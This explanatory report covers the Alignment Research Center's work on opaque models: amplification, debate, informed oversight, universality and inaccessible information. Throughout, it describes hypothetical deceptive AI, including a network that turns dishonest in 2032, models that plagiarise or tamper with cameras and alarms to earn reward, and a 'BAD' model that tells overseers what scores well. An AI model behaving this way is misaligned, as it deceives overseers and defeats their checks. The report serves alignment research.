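# The Alignment Research Center's move from working around opaque models to explaining their internals

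## ARC and the problem of opaque models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on aligning machine-learning systems, which means getting them to pursue what their operators want. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run an alignment team at the AI company OpenAI, founded it in 2021. ARC's early research looked for ways to train a model that would be trustworthy even if nobody understood its inner workings. Since late 2022 it has worked on what sounds like the opposite, and it now describes its topic on its website as "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior". Whether the newer work contradicts the older depends largely on what "opaque" means, because the word has several senses when applied to models.

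### How training produces a network nobody designed

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, with a large stock of adjustable numbers in it called weights. Engineers choose the shape of the calculation and start the weights at random values. They then collect examples, each an input x with a desired output y, and choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the desired one. With θ standing for all the weights together and f_θ(x) for the network's output, the average loss over n examples is

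L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Gradient descent reduces the loss L. For every weight, a computer works out whether a small nudge up or down would reduce the loss. It then moves all the weights θ one small step in the better direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. The largest models have trillions of weights, and no engineer picks the final value of any of them.

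Reinforcement learning (RL) is a variant that replaces the desired outputs with a reward, a score for what the model did, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers now train AI agents this way "to get as much reward as they can" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

The loss L depends only on the network's outputs on the n training inputs, so two networks that agree on those inputs have the same loss, however differently they would behave on others. Which of the two gradient descent finds depends on details of the architecture and the search, in ways nobody can yet predict. In practice, trained networks usually handle new inputs sensibly, but nothing guarantees this, and it is least reliable for inputs that differ most from the tested ones. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) traces the alignment problem to people not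 understanding why a network works, which leaves them with no idea which changes in its inputs would make it stop working.

### Intent alignment, deception and cost

ARC's goal is *intent alignment*. Christiano defines an AI system as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns motive, not competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its operator likes them still counts as aligned. Other researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to include the question of what people's values are or ought to be, and some of them object that the narrow definition obscures urgent problems. ARC has kept the narrow definition.

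The most important failure for the rest of this report is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other goal, and behaves differently when it can. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Because all the training takes place before 2032, this model receives the same reward as an honest one. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) uses a related term, "egregiously misaligned", for an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it.

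A solution must also be *competitive*, meaning that an aligned system costs little more than an unaligned one and performs nearly as well. Christiano's reason for this requirement is partly political. If everybody agrees to run only safe but handicapped systems, anyone who breaks the agreement gains an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very powerful systems could soon overtake the majority who kept to it. Competitiveness is a matter of degree, and in *My research methodology* he writes that it "really matters" whether an aligned method costs 1.01 times as much as the ordinary one or 101 times as much.

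### What "opaque" can mean

Suppose a company trains a small network to answer customers' letters, whose dates are included in the input. The network answers every letter dated before 2032 honestly and later ones dishonestly.

An engineer who opens the file of the network's weights finds, say, fifty thousand unlabeled numbers. She cannot tell that some of them together pick out the year. The network is *opaque to people*, which means that no human can tell from its weights why it behaves as it does.

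The company may never open the file. It may just read the letters and the answers, score the answers, and let gradient descent adjust the network. This is a *behavioural method*, one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The company's scoring would miss the problem even if the network were replaced by ten lines of readable code with a plain test for whether the year is 2032 or later, as long as no test letter carried such a date. We therefore can't infer from this failure how hard the network would be to understand.

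A network is *opaque to algorithms* if no known procedure predicts its behaviour from its weights better than running it many times. The company might want to know what share of the next decade's letters will get a dishonest answer. It could write many imitation letters with suitable dates, run the network on all of them and count the dishonest answers. Or it could try to calculate the share directly from the weights, for instance by working out the average and spread of the values at each stage of the network and carrying these forward to the output. A successful procedure need not produce anything a person could follow, so a network can be opaque to people without being opaque to algorithms. A *white-box method* is any method that uses a model's weights or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input), whether or not anybody understands them.

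*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, on the Alignment Research Center's blog, describes an algorithm that takes the weights of a simple kind of network and estimates its average output over random inputs, to a chosen accuracy, using less computation than running it on samples. The accuracy holds on average over networks with random weights, which are very different from trained language models. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reports that he can generate simple maths problems and measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves them, but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He calls the model a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" that he can only run.

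Whether ARC abandoned its original premise depends on whether the question is about the demand that people understand the model, the use of purely behavioural methods, or the search for an algorithm that can predict a network's behaviour from its weights.

### The premise of 2016

The premise predates ARC. In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment research should concentrate on what he called prosaic AI, meaning artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people might build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He used AGI to mean a system that could replicate the full range of human behaviour. He guessed that a large neural network would supply the fast part of human thinking, simple additions such as memory and attention would supply the rest, and some variant of reinforcement learning would train the whole system. He wrote this before the invention of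 the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent, which he thought high enough to make it a priority.

*Prosaic AI alignment* is the programme of aligning a system built with known machine-learning methods, without waiting for new insight into intelligence. Christiano wrote that nobody would know how to align such an AGI, and that none of the approaches then under discussion was ready to implement. He argued for starting at once mainly because the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on details that later engineering would settle, such as the exact architecture or optimisation strategy, so waiting would teach researchers little that they needed. He also expected the work to carry over to whatever kind of AGI people built.

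Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, thought the programme was probably hopeless. They believed people would be in serious trouble if they built intelligence before understanding it much more deeply. Christiano answered that impossibility is very hard to establish, since the claim has to cover every solution anyone might think of. If prosaic alignment was infeasible, he wanted strong evidence of it early, because the world would then have to rely on coordination between developers.

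The dispute was about understanding intelligence in general. One side wanted a theory of it before anyone built AGI, and the other was willing to do without one. The premise is compatible with both behavioural and white-box methods. Christiano did not say that a trained network could never be understood, that an alignment method may not examine its weights, or that people would have to understand the result.

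The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came closer to a position on model internals in early 2022, when *ARC is hiring!* described the aim as strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and regardless of "how ML models end up working internally". This aim rules out relying on a guess about what the internals will be like, but it doesn't rule out studying them. A method that examined any network it was given and coped with whatever it found would satisfy the aim.

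### The people and the organisations

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI, according to a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). He led the research there on training from human preferences, an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's behaviour supply the reward. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, says he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021, while Christiano mentions only the language model alignment team in his own biography. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC on 27 April 2021 as a nonprofit for research on intent alignment. At the start of 2022, its only researchers were Christiano and Mark Xu.

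ARC also housed a team under Beth Barnes that tested how dangerous the newest models were. Christiano advised the team, but an early page by METR, as it is now called, describes the project as "largely siloed". According to METR's announcement, the team was called ARC Evals until December 2023, when it left ARC to become a separate nonprofit. Its evaluations measure what models do when testers run them, and they have little to do with the theory work in which ARC developed its ideas about opaque models.

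Christiano then spent some years working on evaluations in government. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024), the US Commerce Secretary named him head of AI safety at the institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in April 2024. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models for capabilities relevant to national security. In June 2025, the next Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST.

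Jacob Hilton led ARC before Christiano's return. His profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, (*Jacob Hilton*) lists him as executive director. According to the profile, he trained in pure mathematics, with a doctorate in set theory, then worked at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. In the summer of 2026 Christiano came back as executive director and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano still works one day a week at CAISI. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation says that in his work as a government adviser he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. ARC is still small and lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton.

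### Looking for the story in which it fails

Much of ARC's later work follows from an unusual method that Christiano described in *My research methodology* the year he founded ARC. He alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He discards the algorithm if any such story ends in egregious misalignment or in a system too costly to compete, even if he hasn't shown that the story is likely.

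Christiano's first example is plain human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any course of action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they will rate highly. If the AI's model of the world is better than the raters', some plans may gain influence in ways that are obvious in the model but invisible to a person watching the video, and use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked scene can look better than any real future, so the search selects a plan that fakes one. Christiano thought this "pretty likely eventually" but far from certain. It was consistent with everything he knew about the world, which was enough for him to move on to another algorithm.

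The stories are also checked for flaws. One later proposal was to search only among models of the world that a person can understand. To challenge it, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, with no explicit link from the atoms to the things people care about. This story failed because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. He then replaced the atoms with a model that was simpler than physics but still alien to human concepts, which again posed a problem for the proposal.

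When Christiano can't find a plausible way for an algorithm to fail, he fills in more detail, which makes it easier to attack. If he still can't find one, he wants somebody to build it. When every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the failures into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he also counts as a kind of success. In 2021 he gave himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. Even if he found one, he expected to have only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, not a proof of safety.

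The method is attractive because it is fast. Inventing one way for an algorithm to fail takes far less time than measuring how it behaves. The obvious objection is that real networks do not simulate atoms. Christiano replies that an alignment technique which breaks on simple, idealised thinking is unlikely to work on messy thinking. He argues that a bigger and messier network is more likely to have *some* part with a convenient property, but less likely to have it in *every* part. That seems right for a technique that has to account for the whole network. The argument is weaker against a technique that exploits a regularity real networks happen to share, because ARC would reject such a technique before anybody tried it. ARC concedes on its site that its approach may completely miss strategies of this sort. Christiano also admits that nobody has defined a "plausible" story, so whether a proposal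 survives depends on what its attackers can imagine.

Under this method, a failure story can involve a trained network with any internals that are not plainly absurd, so no proposal can depend on those internals being neatly organized. A designer can either ignore the internals or look for a procedure general enough to handle whatever they contain. Amplification, which Christiano began developing before ARC existed, takes the first approach.

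## Amplification: supervising a model without looking inside it

Human feedback alone stops working when the AI knows more than the people rating it. Christiano's *iterated amplification* tries to keep the overseer (the person or system that judges a model's outputs during training) more capable than the model. The person gets help from many copies of the model. Together they should do a little better than one copy could alone, so the model can learn from their answers. The person then gets help from copies of the improved model, and the process repeats.

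### Splitting a question

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a large network of computers, a job too big for one person to do or judge. A person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. They can then keep splitting each part into smaller questions, down to whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can split the large questions and answer the smallest ones.

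Call the person H and the current model X. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X. One cycle goes as follows:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers Q₁. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
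3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A.
4. Gradient descent trains X to produce A when it receives Q directly, with no help.
5. The improved X takes over as H's assistant, and the cycle starts again.

At first the model X answers at random, so the human H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, which lets H use X to answer slightly harder ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) condenses the method into one operator, Amp(M), which is a human answering a question with access to a model M. Training repeatedly makes M imitate Amp(M), which changes whenever M improves.

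Amplification does not require anyone to write down a goal. To compare two designs for a public transit system, H must weigh cost against usefulness and decide which risks are acceptable. X learns these value judgements from the way H combines the subanswers. The alternative is to train a capable agent to maximise something measurable, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues feared that such an agent would keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

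### One question in two rounds

One task from the 2018 paper is small enough to follow by hand. Take a rule σ that sends each number from 1 to 8 to another one, in the loop 1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 8 → 3 → 6 → 1. The question is where five steps from 1 lead, written σ⁵(1). X sees the whole rule. H can only look up single steps, but knows how to halve a long journey:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

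So H needs to know where two steps from 1 lead, where two more steps lead from there, and then one last step.

In round one, H asks X for σ²(1). X is untrained and might answer 6, which makes H's final answer worthless. But H can answer two-step questions like this one without X, by looking up σ(1) = 4 and then σ(4) = 2. H finds σ²(2) = 5 the same way. After training on many such answers, X can answer two-step and three-step questions directly.

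In round two, H asks again for σ²(1), and X returns 2. H then asks for σ²(2), and X returns 5. H looks up σ(5) and gives the correct answer, 8. X trains on this answer and others of the same kind, and learns to answer questions of four to seven steps directly. A third round would extend this to 15 steps and a fifth to 63, while H would still ask only two subquestions and do at most one look-up. The real experiment ran these stages together as one continuous process.

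### HCH

In 2016 Christiano gave a name to the ideal limit of this process: HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. If H(Q, M) is what the person answers to Q when consulting M, then

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

Written out in full, this is an endless tree of people. The person at the top asks copies of themselves subquestions, those copies ask further copies subquestions of their own, and no one works for longer than, say, a day. Christiano considered it the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

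It is unclear how much such a tree could do. Suppose the person has never learned calculus and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. No copy can learn the theory in a day. The understanding would have to be spread over a great many copies, which would have to write correct sentences about the theory even though none of them understood it. Christiano called this a hard problem. He also suspected that a version built on imitation would achieve less than the underlying learning algorithm could, while a version that trained the model to maximise the overseer's evaluation probably would not have this limitation. If he was right about imitation, the form of amplification that is easiest to describe would not be competitive.

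### What the scheme needs from the model

Amplification requires two kinds of access to X. H must be able to ask it questions and read its answers, and the training program must be able to adjust it towards the answers the team gave. Gradient descent changes X's weights, but neither H nor any program has to work out what the weights do. Any other trainable system that answers questions could replace X. Amplification is therefore a behavioural method, and it would work the same way on a network that was opaque to both people and algorithms.

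X doesn't have to reason as H does. The tree of subquestions only generates training data, and the trained model may solve the task "in a totally different way". Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. The drawback is that the team's transcripts can show why an answer is right, but not why X, the model a company would eventually deploy, gives it.

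The team is also expensive to run. In 2017 Christiano sketched an acceptable added cost. If the overseer costs a thousand times as much to run as the model, and training consults it once for every ten thousand runs of the model, it adds 0.01% × 1,000 = 10% to the cost. He allowed another 10% for learning a reward and making the model robust. He would have been happy with the total of 20%, and hoped the fraction would shrink as the algorithms improved.

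### The argument for safety

The case for amplification is an induction. It starts from a person who wants the right thing. If an aligned overseer trains a model that is weaker than itself, and the training works, the model is aligned. If the person then works with copies of that aligned model, the team is aligned too, and more capable than the model, so it can oversee a slightly stronger one:

aligned Xₙ → aligned Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ) → aligned Xₙ₊₁.

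Christiano compared the overseer's position to that of twenty people supervising one person who is very slightly smarter than any of them. The overseer never has to outwit a superintelligence without first building up to it.

He did not claim to have proved either step. In 2017 he thought there was perhaps as much as a 50 per cent chance that the basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning agents safely. Some critics think the first step contains the whole alignment problem, since anyone who could organise twenty AIs into a team that was smarter than its members and still aligned would already understand alignment. The first step looks easy in the permutation task because the halving rule is always correct there, but nobody has a rule like that for designing a transit system. The second step assumes, among other things, that the overseer can find out what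 the model knows when it judges the model's answers.

Even if both steps usually hold, small errors can grow from round to round. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred times, and the team combines ten of its answers, any of which can spoil the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, and a model that imitates the team faithfully will fail just as often. If every round combines ten answers this way, a model that starts with one harmful answer in a million will give harmful answers 63 per cent of the time after six rounds.

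Christiano's remedy was to have three copies discuss the question, each propose an action, and then choose the proposal that most of them approve of. If each copy has probability p of going bad, and two good copies can always recognise each other's proposals, the group fails only when at least two copies are bad, and the probability of that is roughly 3p². If a team relies on ten answers chosen this way, the probability that at least one vote fails is about 30p². This is lower than p whenever p is below one in thirty; if p is 1 per cent, for example, the team's failure rate is 0.3 per cent. In this best case, a team could therefore become both more capable and more reliable.

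The best case depends on strong assumptions. Voting achieves nothing if, for example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random and can't tell which of the others' answers are good. It also fails if the bad copy is much cleverer than the other two and can persuade them. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but if a particular question always makes the model misbehave, all three copies will misbehave on it.

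The more serious gap is that a model might behave well only where somebody checks. In the interview with Filan, Christiano imagined a system that works well except that in "one in every quadrillion decisions" it tries to kill all the humans. Training would almost certainly never include that decision, and making it even once would do too much harm for good average behaviour to offset.

Amplification also wouldn't catch the letter-answering network that turns dishonest in 2032. The test letters are all dated before then, so the network would answer them honestly however well H judged the answers. Copies of the network would also work as H's assistants, and H would have no reason to distrust them because they too behave well before 2032.

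A related problem arises when a single model is both trainee and assistant. It could learn to skew the evaluations, which might then reward more skewing. Christiano suggested that H should sometimes decide without the model's help, or consult an older version of it.

In 2018, Christiano named two possible remedies for the problem of unchecked inputs. One was adversarial training, in which the overseer invents situations where the model seems likely to misbehave and trains it on those. The other was a white-box method, in which the overseer examines how the model is thinking and penalises thinking that would lead to trouble elsewhere. So even while amplification was his main proposal, he was open to looking inside the model for the part of the problem that amplification left unsolved.

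### The 2018 experiments

It was unclear whether the cycle could train a network, because X learns from a target that keeps changing and is not checked against any outside standard of correctness. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five small algorithmic tasks. One was following a permutation, as above, but with 64 elements and up to 63 steps. The others were finding the value of a variable at the end of a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network of one-way links, and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to.

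A short script, rather than a person, played H and split each question by a fixed rule. The researchers then trained a second network, H′, to imitate the script. H′ and copies of X together produced the answers that X, a transformer, learned from. X began with problems of size 8, and the size grew towards 64 each time X could predict at least 85 per cent of the answers that H′ and the copies produced.

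The researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the network trains on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown", and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 calls to the script (for the chains of definitions) and 24,000 (for the shortest paths). This is the paper's most encouraging result, because no human expert could label tens of millions of examples. The researchers warned that realistic tasks would need many more calls.

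The permutation results show errors growing. X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at each level than X was on questions one level shallower, because the team needed several correct subanswers at once. These losses were small enough for X to keep learning, but they came from ordinary mistakes on problems only a few levels deep. They don't show how often a powerful model would give a deliberately harmful answer.

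The script's rules were correct by design, so the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The tasks had known answers, so the results were easy to score, but nobody needed amplification to solve them. The researchers chose in advance a range of questions that covered every subquestion the script would produce. The designer of a real system would have to work out that range. The researchers also trained X by imitation, although they expected it to be trained on a learned reward in many important applications. Because the test questions came from the same families as the training questions, a network with a hidden trigger could have passed the tests. The experiments showed that the training cycle can be stable and require little expert time, but they did not test the argument for safety.

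### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a related scheme in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In amplification a separate copy answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the two competitors give the answers and pick out the line of argument that matters most, so the person never has to see the whole tree of arguments.

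In a first test, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to convince a simple classifier that received only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The judge was a program, as in the amplification experiments.

Like amplification, debate in its basic form needs only the model's statements and a training signal. Irving and colleagues also suggested a white-box variant in which each debater can read the other's activations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover. They did not design debate to make models robust on unfamiliar inputs, and they expected it to need other methods as well.

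By the end of 2021 Christiano was describing both schemes to Filan as past work. Other researchers continued to develop debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the original theory's assumption that an honest debater could simulate an exponentially long computation, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) followed. Whether debate leads to the truth was still unsettled in the autumn of 2026, when *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) appeared.

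## Informed oversight, universality and inaccessible information

The safety argument for amplification depends on the overseer knowing at least as much as the model it judges. Adding people, copies of the model and time does not guarantee this. Between 2016 and 2020, Christiano tried to specify what the overseer would have to know, and his answers increasingly concerned what happened inside the model.

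### A copied story

Suppose a company trains an AI to write original short stories, and an overseer scores each one. The model's original stories earn 6 points. The model has also memorised an obscure novella from its training data, and if it moves the plot to another country and renames the characters, the result earns 9. The overseer would give a story they knew was plagiarised a very low score, but nothing in the text shows that this one is copied. Gradient descent therefore makes copying more common.

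In 2016, Christiano introduced what he called the *informed oversight* problem, in which an overseer can't reward an action correctly because the model knows something relevant about it that the overseer does not. He used plagiarism as an example. If a model writes a story by disguising an existing book, even a cleverer overseer may not detect the plagiarism, because it sees only the story and has to find the book. Checking the story against ten million books at one per second would take almost four months.

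Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposed detecting cheating only rarely, but making the penalty large enough to compensate. In the story example, the overseer could compare each story with one book picked at random. The chance of picking the right book is one in ten million and copying gains 3 points, so with a penalty of more than 30 million points, copying loses points on average. But an AI that learns by trial and error could copy a million stories and still have only about a 10 per cent chance of ever being penalized. Saunders has to assume that the AI correctly models how the reward works, and that the overseer has a set of hints that is sure to include the incriminating one. A library catalogue would work for plagiarism, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for most things a model might conceal.

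When a reader of his posts asked for an example with higher stakes than art, Christiano described an AI that protects a computer network. The AI gets a high reward when its owner sees no sign of an attack. Training then favours any action that leaves the owner seeing no sign of one, including an action that disables the alarms. The owner could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not realise what the action did.

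The reader suggested giving a low score to any action the overseer doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an AI trained this way would lose to one trained by a less careful developer. Actions also don't divide neatly into those people understand and those they don't, since any real action has some consequences nobody has thought of. The reader also suggested making the AI explain itself. But the overseer may need a hint about why an action is bad, and an AI seeking approval has no reason to give one. A hint also may not convey what a model has learned from complicated patterns across its whole training set. The overseer can study the same data, but it isn't guaranteed to extract everything gradient descent did.

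The problem persists. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

One natural remedy is to show the overseer how the model arrived at its action. *Informed oversight*, an article on the reference website Arbital, points out that the overseer would then have to understand something about the model's mental architecture, and says that a solution making only weak assumptions about that architecture would be preferable. ARC had the same motive when it later sought a strategy that would work whatever the internals turned out to be like.

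### Three tools for the worst case

An overseer that solved informed oversight would still score only the actions it saw. On 1 February 2018, three years before he founded ARC, Christiano published a list of three candidate tools for dealing with the actions it didn't see. He wanted to rule out malign failures, in which a model keeps acting competently but for the wrong goal, and would tolerate ordinary mistakes. One tool was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail. The search will always miss some failures. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, a year's search finds about 24, and a search a thousand times as long finds only ten more. Christiano suggested helping the adversary by letting it read the model's internals, or even control part of the computation directly. Another tool, verification, looks for a proof that no input makes the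 model misbehave. Such proofs are very hard for any interesting network, and it is unclear exactly what they should prove.

The third tool, *transparency*, was the white-box remedy of examining the model's thinking. Christiano was hopeful about it because gradient descent can make a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure has to use that intelligence, so some of the machinery behind it should be running on ordinary training inputs, where an overseer can look for it. The letter-answering network, for instance, has to check the year on every letter, including those dated 2026. Christiano expected an amplified overseer to do the examining, since deeply understanding a model probably requires being much smarter than it. He also warned against repeatedly training away whatever the overseer found, because this might leave only the failures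 that the overseer couldn't understand.

### Knowing everything a model knows

Informed oversight requires the overseer to know what the model knows, but it is unclear what "know" means for a network. Christiano tried to define it in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019).

The overseer A is a system that answers questions, such as HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. One can find out what A believes by asking it, but this won't work for C, the computation that A has to judge, because C may not use language or may answer dishonestly. Christiano therefore considered every reasonable way of *ascribing* beliefs to C. If C outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, then C "knows" that 113,327 is prime. If C plays chess, one can infer from its moves what it thinks a pawn is worth, assuming it is trying to win. An ascription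 is unreasonable if the ascription, rather than C, works out the answer. For example, a program that answers yes to everything does not know that Fermat's last theorem is true, even though it would answer yes if asked.

A is *ascription universal* if an observer who learned both A's beliefs and those ascribed to C would always side with A, for every computation C and every reasonable ascription. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for A's, 𝔼ᶜ for those ascribed to C, and Φ for any suitably simple fact about the last two. Then for every bounded quantity X,

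𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)].

Let X be 1 if the short story is copied and 0 if it isn't. Suppose A puts the chance of copying at 5 per cent, while the model's internal state implies 95 per cent. If learning the 95 per cent figure would change the observer's estimate at all, A fails the test, because a universal overseer would already have taken the model's evidence into account. No fixed A could do this for every computation C, so the definition lets the overseer, written A[C], become more powerful as C does. Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C.

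Such an overseer would solve the reward problem. Let U(a) be how good action a really is, and let the overseer assign the reward r(a) = 𝔼ᴬ[U(a)]. If the trained model always picks the action with the higher reward, and it picks a₁ over a₂, then 𝔼ᴬ[U(a₁)] is at least 𝔼ᴬ[U(a₂)]. The observer trusts A's expectations over the model's and over their own, so the observer must also expect a₁ to be at least as good. Copying would no longer earn extra reward, since the overseer would have the information about the book whenever the model did.

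The argument doesn't cover situations that never came up in training. The overseer may know everything the letter-answering network knows about a letter from 2026 but miss the network's unused rule for 2032. Catching that rule would still take something like the tools on the 2018 list.

The definition of universality also depends on the observer. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Christiano's point of view unless Alice knows everything he knows. He considered this a defect and hoped someone would find a definition that avoided it.

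Universality depends on a computation's internals, so two computations with identical outputs can differ in whether they meet it. Christiano's example is a pair of programs that give the same answers, one by working them out and the other from a lucky guess written into the code. An observer might trust only the first. He offered no method for reading a computation. The ways of ascribing beliefs were hypothetical, and he did not intend anyone to run them on a real network. For a practical version, he considered debaters that share the network's weights and activations throughout its training, and HCH equipped with interpretability tools. He did not think any of these would plausibly be universal without some further mechanism, and he preferred to study the idealised case first.

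Christiano's examples illustrate what that mechanism would have to do. A program that makes short deductions from axioms causes little trouble, because the overseer can repeat the deductions, notice that they fit the training data, and conclude that the axioms are probably true. A more alien program might forecast the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain mathematical constraints and reading the forecast off one corner. The other entries may encode accurate beliefs about the economy, but they are unlabeled, so the overseer would have to search for which entry represents which fact. Christiano hoped that this search would not be much harder than finding the program, though he called the discussion "pretty speculative". He worried most about computations that work in practice without an understandable argument for why they work.

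This requirement is still weaker than full understanding. Christiano remarked to a commenter that linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, although choosing the line by hand would be much more work. Only the amplified overseer has to know what the network knows, so the overseer could meet the standard even if the network stayed opaque to people.

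### What can be checked and what is merely known

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) gave a reason to doubt that amplification would produce such an overseer. To predict what Alice will say next, a model may also represent what she is thinking. Its trainers can check the prediction by waiting for her to speak, but they can't check what she is thinking. Information is *accessible* if people can check it, perhaps with the help of other accessible information, or if a model that learns to give checkable answers also gets this one right. For example, a model trained on tomorrow's weather might also be right about next week's. All other information is *inaccessible*. How much money a person really has, for example, is harder to check than what their bank statement says.

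Call the model that predicts Alice's words M. The trainers would like to turn it into M*, which uses the same knowledge to report honestly what she is thinking. They choose a loss L(x, y) that penalises an answer y to question x if it is wrong on a matter they can check, or if it is implausible or inconsistent on a matter they can't. Christiano then imagined a third model, BAD, which answers every question with whatever will get the lowest loss:

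BAD(x) = argmin_y L(x, y), so that L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M*(x)) for every x.

M* can at best match BAD's loss. If Alice is miserable but hides it well, M* outputs that she is miserable and is penalised for an implausible answer, whereas BAD outputs that she is fine. Improving L doesn't remove the problem, because the trainers have to compute L from things they can check, and BAD minimises whatever they compute. BAD may also be easier to learn, because it only has to replace one question with another, while M* needs extra machinery to put its internal representations into words. The inequality assumes that BAD predicts the loss perfectly, which a weak model wouldn't. Christiano expected models to predict it well enough by the time they reached human level.

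This becomes a safety problem because inaccessible facts are useful. He compared an AI restricted to accessible facts with a company that makes every decision by testing two options and keeping the one that scores better on some easily measured result. The company would use up everything it didn't measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality. An AI free to use all its knowledge would outcompete the restricted one, and could be dangerous if it pursued almost any accessible goal that rewards gathering influence. Helping people flourish, by contrast, requires access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them.

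Amplification doesn't obviously help, because a network can acquire knowledge by trial and error that no team of people, however well organised, would write down in an answer, so the next model would never learn it from them. Christiano did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate alone could be a scalable solution. He still thought amplification was by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, and he knew of no other approach that made progress on this problem. When a commenter asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said no and explained that he was trying to identify the hard cases.

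Several of his possible responses depend on how BAD and M* work. BAD must work out the truth and then decide what to say, so M* might need less computation than BAD. Understanding what a model was doing, "even crudely", might also be enough to distinguish them, though he knew of no concrete proposal for doing so. A purely behavioural test can't distinguish them on questions where they give the same answer.

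Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) treated Christiano's post as a case against the whole practice of searching for models by scoring their outputs. Flint imagined a world that has machine learning but not Newton's law of gravity. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it learns to predict the planets very accurately, presumably by discovering something equivalent to that law. But the trainers don't know the law themselves, so if they ask the network for an explanation, they can only reward one that sounds right. Flint concluded that people need to see how a model works inside before they can judge its honesty, and he wanted more AI to be built by design, the way engineers build aeroplanes.

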